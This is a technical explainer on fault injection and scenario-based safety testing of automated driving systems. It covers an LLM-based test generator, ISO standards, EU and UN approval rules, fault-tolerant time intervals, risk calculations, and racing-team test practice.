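An injection campaign also needs a fault model for each fault. Ready-made routines save some of the programming. The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues has preset values for each severity level and a scheduler that applies a fault to consecutive frames, leaving clean frames before and after. The presets also enlarge the campaign, since 94 routines at up to four levels give as many as 376 variants. The engineer still has to decide which variants are realistic for a particular car.

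### FaultGene

*FaultGene*, published in October 2026, uses a language model to write fault tests for hardware-in-the-loop testing. The engineer supplies a working scenario in the Scenic language and specifies the fault's type, starting condition and severity. The model then writes a new Scenic program meant to reproduce the fault's effect with the same road, vehicles and manoeuvre.

The developers trained it in two stages. They first produced corrected examples:

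1. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, writes a candidate program.
2. A test rig runs the program with the driving stack on an embedded computer.
3. A second model, which can interpret video, scores features of the run from 0 to 1, such as the type of road and whether another car cuts in. FaultGene compares the scores with those for a test of the same fault that engineers made by hand, and rejects the program if any feature differs too much.
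4. FaultGene also checks that the fault did some harm, such as a near collision or an interrupted manoeuvre. It rejects runs that ended early, left traffic deadlocked or never triggered the fault.
5. The language model receives a description of the problems and rewrites the program until it passes.

The developers then fine-tuned the language model on 600 scenario-fault pairs, each with its corrected program. The fine-tuned model writes a test in one attempt, without a hand-made example to copy or any rewriting. They tested it on 200 other pairs, using a modular stack and PilotNet, a neural network that steers directly from camera images.

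| Driving system | Language model | Alignment score | Programs that compiled | Compiled programs that ran to the end | Share of all programs that ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Before training | 0.45 | 68% | 81% | 55% |
| Modular | After training | 0.89 | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| PilotNet | Before training | 0.43 | 71% | 74% | 53% |
| PilotNet | After training | 0.86 | 94% | 90% | 85% |

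The last column is the product of the two before it. Before training, most failures came from syntax errors, invalid parameters or impossible starting positions, such as overlapping vehicles. After training, between one in nine and one in seven programs still failed, but these failures are easy to spot and discard.

A program that runs but tests the wrong thing is harder to notice. The alignment score is meant to catch this by measuring how closely a run resembles the hand-made one, but it comes from the same video model that chose the training examples, and the paper reports no check by human reviewers. The results also cover only a few manoeuvres, so they don't show how well FaultGene would handle an unfamiliar one, such as a roundabout.

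The check for harm may also bias the tests. If the stack can tolerate a fault, the correct result is a safe drive, but FaultGene treats the program as a failure and may make the fault more severe. The results are consistent with a small bias of this kind. In 11 of 12 comparisons with lost camera frames, the modular stack's mission completion rate was 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points lower in FaultGene's tests than in the hand-made ones.

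The exception was the hardest case, overtaking with 10% of frames lost. The stack completed 62% of missions in FaultGene's tests and 55% in the hand-made ones, so the generated tests understated the danger. They did reproduce the main pattern, which was that lost frames harmed overtaking most.

### Does FaultGene save 72 times the work?

The paper says that FaultGene prepares tests 72 times faster, because it needs ten minutes per fault type and an engineer needs 12 hours. The 12 hours is an assumption, not a measurement. The saving also applies only to preparation. For 20 fault types and 1,000 runs, each with two minutes of setup and ten of driving, the paper estimates:

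| Task | By hand | With FaultGene |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing 20 fault types | 240 h | 3.33 h |
| 1,000 runs of 12 minutes | 200 h | 200 h |
| Total | 440 h | 203.33 h |

The whole campaign is therefore 2.16 times faster, not 72. For $R$ runs and $K$ fault types, the totals in hours are:

$$T_{\text{hand}} = 0.2R + 12K \qquad T_{\text{FaultGene}} = 0.2R + \tfrac{K}{6}$$

The saving is largest when there are many fault types and few runs of each. With 10,000 runs instead of 1,000, it is only about 11% of the total. The saving also depends on the assumption that an engineer needs 12 hours per fault type. At two hours, FaultGene would cut the original campaign from 240 to 203 hours, or by 15%.

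These totals leave out the work of building FaultGene. Each of the 600 training pairs needed at least one run of the generated program and one of the hand-made reference test. At 12 minutes a run, that is 240 hours on the rig, slightly more than FaultGene saves in the 20-fault example. Engineers also had to make the reference tests. A team that builds such a tool from scratch would therefore need several campaigns to make up for this work, but a team that can reuse the trained model would benefit sooner.

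The total also adds engineers' hours to machine hours, which understates the benefit to a team short of staff. Preparing 20 fault types by hand would take one engineer six working weeks, while the rig can run day and night and finish 1,000 tests in just over eight days.

Extra rigs can shorten the running time. The developers estimate that a rig costs less than $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car such as a Tesla Model Y. For the price of the car, a team could buy ten rigs and finish the 200 hours of runs in 20 hours.

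## How are the two methods used to judge whether a self-driving system is safe?

### Malfunctions and inadequate software

The car industry's standards divide safety in almost the same way as the two test methods. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning components. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but can't handle a situation. Su, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems*, consider ISO 26262 alone insufficient for automated driving and treat ISO 21448 as its complement.

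Autoware hit other road users after its lidar stopped sending data, a failure that falls under ISO 26262. It also treated an uphill ramp as an obstacle even though nothing had broken, and that failure falls under ISO 21448.

Combined failures don't fit neatly under either standard. For example, the camera-only car coped well with lost frames until it had to overtake. Su and colleagues propose searching for dangerous road conditions and vulnerable vehicle components together, then injecting faults into the combinations. Their case study covers one object detector, which worked by day but struggled when something blocked part of the image. They give no figures, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works.

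ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at several stages of development, according to *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving* by Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues. Early on, engineers use it to check that the specification covers what happens when something breaks. Later they use it to check the finished safety mechanisms, which never act during normal driving. These tests cover hardware, software and the whole system.

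The standard rates a hazard by its severity, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could avoid harm, which it calls controllability. A driverless car needs a different definition of controllability, so Juez Uriagereka and colleagues use the vehicle's own ability to react in time to avoid harm. Where a person still has to take over, engineers also need to measure that person's reactions. AP's *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026) describes volunteers sitting in real cars inside a 360-degree simulator while General Motors records their eye movements and signs of stress.

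Neither standard supplies a ready-made way to judge whether a simulated drive was safe. *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms*, by Awaad, Elged and colleagues, uses three rules based on the two standards that a program can check during a simulation: keep a safe distance, obey the speed limit and keep the collision rate below a threshold. Apollo 8.0 followed another car in CARLA for 135 seconds without breaking any of them. When the researchers edited Apollo's planning code to double the speed limit it used, it committed 227 violations in 120 seconds. When they disabled its safeguards against following too closely, it broke the distance rule, and when the car ahead also braked suddenly, Apollo hit it.

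A car given a speed limit twice as high as the real one will obviously speed, so this mainly tests the checking program. The program counts every time step at which a rule is broken, so the 227 violations aren't 227 separate incidents. Awaad and colleagues also had to choose the numbers in the rules, and they calculated the safe distance with a response time of 0.01 seconds. At 30 km/h, a response time of half a second would more than double the required distance, so Apollo might not have passed a stricter version of the rule.

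### What European regulators test

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. It treats a vehicle's safety with and without a fault as two parts of one assessment.

| | Nothing broken | Something broken |
|---|---|---|
| What the car must do | Avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions | Diagnose the fault and, if it can no longer drive, stop in the safest possible place |
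| What the manufacturer must prepare | Scenarios for normal and critical situations | Scenarios for failures |
| What the authority checks | Selected functions on a track, and behaviour in real traffic | The reaction to a simulated fault in any individual unit |

The scenario requirements are precise. For example, the car must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than

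$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

at the moment when the other vehicle is 30 cm inside the lane. Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the car's maximum braking (6 m/s² for an ordinary car), $\rho$ is the delay before it brakes (0.1 s) and $\tau$ is the time it needs to reach full braking (0.3 s). The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

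In the invented cut-in test, the ego vehicle was closing in at 8 m/s, which gives a threshold of about 0.92 seconds. In the version that ended in a collision, the other car took 2.5 seconds to change lane. If it moved sideways at a steady speed, it was 30 cm inside the lane about a third of the way through, when the gap was about 18 m, or 2.3 seconds to collision. This is above the threshold, so the slow stack would have failed the EU test. Reviewers of simulated crashes can disagree about whether the other driver was to blame, but in this situation the regulation's numerical threshold decides the question.

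It also allows for physical limits. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If the pedestrian steps out from behind something, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

The failure requirements are much less specific. The authority has to check how the car reacts to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in the signals a failed unit would send, which is fault injection at the unit's output. But the regulation doesn't specify which faults to inject, how many, or in what traffic situation. Most faults in the DriveFI and Autoware experiments did no harm when injected at an ordinary moment, so a few spot checks on an empty track could easily miss a dangerous one.

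Most of the evidence about faults therefore has to come from the manufacturer. It must analyse how its system can fail, and the authority inspects that analysis along with the test plans and results. The regulation's examples of suitable methods include hardware-in-the-loop testing and STPA, the hazard analysis that Rubaiyat and colleagues used to choose when to inject faults.

Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage, if they show that its results agree with physical tests. They can't use it to replace the physical tests the regulation lists.

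The EU added more concrete failure tests in March 2026. Until then it had limited approvals of fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The tests for valet parking include ordinary scenarios, such as an object in the car's path or another vehicle with right of way, and four failures that the tester causes while the car is driving:

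- interrupting the wireless connection to the car park's equipment
- cutting the data connection of a sensor that covers the car's path
- causing a critical fault in the car park's equipment
- disabling or damaging a relevant system in the vehicle

Autoware would have failed a test like the sensor one, because it kept driving without lidar data in the experiment by Matos and colleagues. The sensor test takes place in a car park, where cars drive much more slowly, so it wouldn't show on its own how a car copes with the same failure in city traffic. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so two authorities could judge the same result differently.

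### The UN, China and the United States

On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also meant for countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

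Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The UN rules require manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to present a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also centres on a safety case.

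The UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, a co-chair of the group that drafted them explained at a meeting. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the meeting report. Regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

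The assessment also covers how the system handles failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* page lists performance in normal, critical and failure situations among the subjects of the official guidance. A June 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to describe how the car responds to failures, for example by switching to a backup, and to document the limits of each simulation tool. A manufacturer could meet such requirements with a large fault injection campaign or a much smaller set of tests, so a lot will depend on how critically the assessors read the safety case.

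China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one within their operating area. The standards will build on the UN rules with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The draft includes standardised test scenarios and was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026, according to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. Standardised scenarios make cars easier to compare, but a manufacturer could tune its software to them.

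US federal regulators have focused on other things. In early 2026 the road-safety agency NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft UN rules to help it decide the US position and possible domestic measures. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing vehicle standards apply to automated vehicles. The agency also requires companies to report certain incidents, and in 2026 it sought to renew this requirement in a streamlined form. These reports describe what went wrong on real roads only after it has happened.

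### How quickly must the car react to a fault?

The EU regulation requires a car to respond safely to a fault but gives no general time limit. Engineers have to work out how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous, which they call the fault-tolerant time interval. Fault injection can measure it. The tester picks a scenario and a safety limit, runs the scenario without faults (the golden run), then repeats it with the same fault lasting longer each time until the car breaks the limit.

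Juez Uriagereka and colleagues tested the steering of a simulated city car driving through a curve at up to 45 km/h. The car was 1.19 m wide and the lane 2.5 m, so it could drift 0.655 m to either side before leaving the lane. The steering also had to stay within its mechanical range. The researchers corrupted the satellite position and the steering commands for different lengths of time. The car could tolerate a permanent failure of satellite positioning for 177 milliseconds, during which it travelled about 2.2 m.

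The paper also describes 625 and 645 milliseconds as the worst cases for two groups of faults. This is hard to reconcile with a result of 177 milliseconds, because a designer would have to plan for the shortest interval.

In the van example, the car can tolerate a fault that hides the van for up to half a second, because it must start braking within that time to avoid a crash. If the fault never ends, the car hits the van after 2.5 seconds, so a tester who leaves the fault on and times the crash will get an answer five times too long. If it takes 0.2 seconds to notice that perception has failed, the backup has 0.3 seconds to take over.

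The half-second interval assumes the car brakes at 5 m/s². Under the EU regulation, a car that stops itself because of a fault should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except in severe failures. At 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, which reduces the interval to zero.

The interval also depends on the situation, so engineers need the shortest one among all the situations the car should handle. A scenario search can help find it, since tools such as AV-FUZZER look for the situations with the least room to stop.

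### From test results to risk

A company can't approve a car on the grounds that 3% of injected faults caused a crash, because that figure doesn't tell it how often the car will crash on the road. For faults, the expected rate of harm is

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \sum_f \sum_s \lambda_f \, p_s \, h_{f,s}$$

Here $\lambda_f$ is how often fault $f$ occurs per hour of driving, $p_s$ is the share of driving time the car spends in situation $s$, and $h_{f,s}$ is the probability of harm if the fault occurs in that situation. Fault injection estimates only $h_{f,s}$. $\lambda_f$ has to come from component tests and repair records, and $p_s$ from traffic data.

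Suppose that a fault blinds the car for one second every 100,000 hours. During one thousandth of its driving time, the car is in a situation where a second of blindness could matter, and in half of those cases it crashes. The crash rate from this fault is then

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} \times 0.5 = 5 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

If the dangerous situation is ten times as common as assumed, the risk is ten times as high, and more fault injection would not reveal the mistake.

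The formula also assumes that faults occur independently of the situation, which isn't always true. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a crowded road overloaded the computer and made it respond late. For a fault like that, the engineer needs a separate fault rate for each situation.

The intact software adds its own risk:

$$R_{\text{intact}} = \sum_s n_s \, q_s$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of times per hour that the car meets situation $s$, and $q_s$ is the probability that the working software causes harm in it. Scenario tests estimate $q_s$, and $n_s$ again has to come from traffic data.

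Engineers need a target to judge the total against. A footnote in the EU regulation gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, buses and trucks, although manufacturers may justify another measure. This is 100 times less strict than the one catastrophic failure per billion hours that Concas and colleagues calculated for a fleet of a million cars. To compare a crash rate with the EU figure, engineers also have to estimate how many crashes would be fatal.

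### What a clean result proves

A fault-injection campaign that finds no hazards doesn't show that the probability of a hazard is zero. If each random fault has a probability $h$ of causing a hazard, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-h)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of $h$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

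DriveFI's 2,400 random processor faults caused no hazards, so the upper bound on the hazard rate is 3/2,400, or about 0.125% per fault. This bound applies only to faults of that kind, at random moments in those scenarios, in that version of the software. The scenarios were not a random sample of real driving, so the bound for the road could be higher. Runs in which the software crashed or hung were also counted as safe.

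Multiplying the bound by the fault rate gives a limit on the risk. If such faults got past the hardware's protections once every 10,000 hours, which is an invented figure, the limit would be $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ hazards per hour. In general, the number of clean runs needed to keep the risk below a target $R$ is

$$n \approx \frac{3\lambda}{R}$$

With one fault every 10,000 hours and a target of $10^{-7}$, this is 3,000 runs. With one fault every 100 hours, it is 300,000.

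Injection testing takes less driving time than road testing because the tester doesn't have to wait for a rare fault to happen. To show with the same confidence that a car causes fewer than $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour by driving alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. Injection reduces only the driving needed to estimate $R_{\text{fault}}$. Even a perfect injection campaign would not show whether the software can handle the ramp that Autoware handled incorrectly.

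Calculating an upper bound requires random faults. If a guided search such as DriveFI's finds no hazards, that may be more reassuring than finding none in 2,400 random runs, but it gives no upper bound because the search doesn't sample faults at the rates they occur.

### What developers publish

It is hard to tell from public documents how much fault injection companies do. In a December 2025 paper on a racing car, Lambertini and colleagues describe Waymo's safety report, a paper on Waymo's simulator Waymax, and a safety report from Uber, and conclude that none of them mentions injecting faults in simulation. Waymo's report describes fuzzing, in which engineers repeat a scenario with other road users in different positions or on different paths. Waymax starts from a few seconds of recorded traffic and checks whether vehicles collide or leave the road. Uber's report describes repeating tests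 after software changes and checking that the software works with its maps.

This is weak evidence about what companies do now. The two safety reports date from 2018, and Waymax is a research simulator, not a description of Waymo's full test programme. A company might also inject faults on test benches or real cars, or not publish the work. It would be surprising if a robotaxi company never tested what happens when a sensor fails, but these documents don't show how thorough that testing is.

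Lambertini and colleagues use both methods in the same set of tests. Two files define each test. One sets the starting conditions, such as the car's position and speed, and the other lists commands to send at particular points on the track. Those commands can include faults, so the team can repeat an overtaking manoeuvre with and without a fault.

Whenever somebody proposes a change to the code, a server automatically runs a basic driving scenario. It can add others that suit the change, such as a batch of overtaking tests for new overtaking code. If any run fails a check, the proposed change fails too. The team sorts faults into three groups with different standards for success:

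| Group | Example | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Small delays or odd values in sensor data | Keep driving normally |
| Severe | Long sensor delays, or loss of the main controller | Stop without leaving the track |
| Unrecoverable | Crash of the localisation module | Brake hard with the steering straight, and stay on the track at moderate speed on a straight |

Fault injection needs a different oracle from normal driving, because an unexpected stop is a failure in an ordinary test but the correct response to a severe fault. For tests with severe faults, the team turns off every check except whether the car left the track.

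In one test, the car approached a slower opponent at 270 km/h on a simulated oval in Las Vegas. As it began to overtake, the injector removed all satellite and optical sensor data and delayed the motion sensors and the lidar-based position estimate by 100 milliseconds. The car swayed slightly, completed the manoeuvre and stopped safely. When the team increased the delay of the position estimate to 500 milliseconds, the car hit its opponent and left the track. At 270 km/h, a car covers 7.5 m in 100 milliseconds and 37.5 m in 500. The longest delay the car can handle safely lies between these two values, and the team can find it by raising the delay in steps.

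During a race in Abu Dhabi on 27 April 2024, the car lost its motion-sensor data for 400 milliseconds as it entered a corner, and its lidar-based position estimate drifted off the track. The software rejected the estimate and stopped the car. The team later injected the same fault in simulation to see what would have happened if the car had kept going. The simulated car stayed close to its true path for a while without the lidar estimate, then stopped when its uncertainty about its position passed a set limit. If the lidar system could have restarted before then, the car could have stayed in the race. Using a recorded fault also reduces doubt about whether an injected error is realistic.

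This approach would be useful for road cars, but the racing results don't show how well it would work on them. The simulator produces no lidar or camera data, so it can't test perception. The other cars are "ghosts" that the ego vehicle can drive through, and the program works out afterwards whether they would have collided. Lambertini and colleagues describe individual examples but don't report how many bugs the combined tests have found, or how many of those a scenario test alone would have missed.
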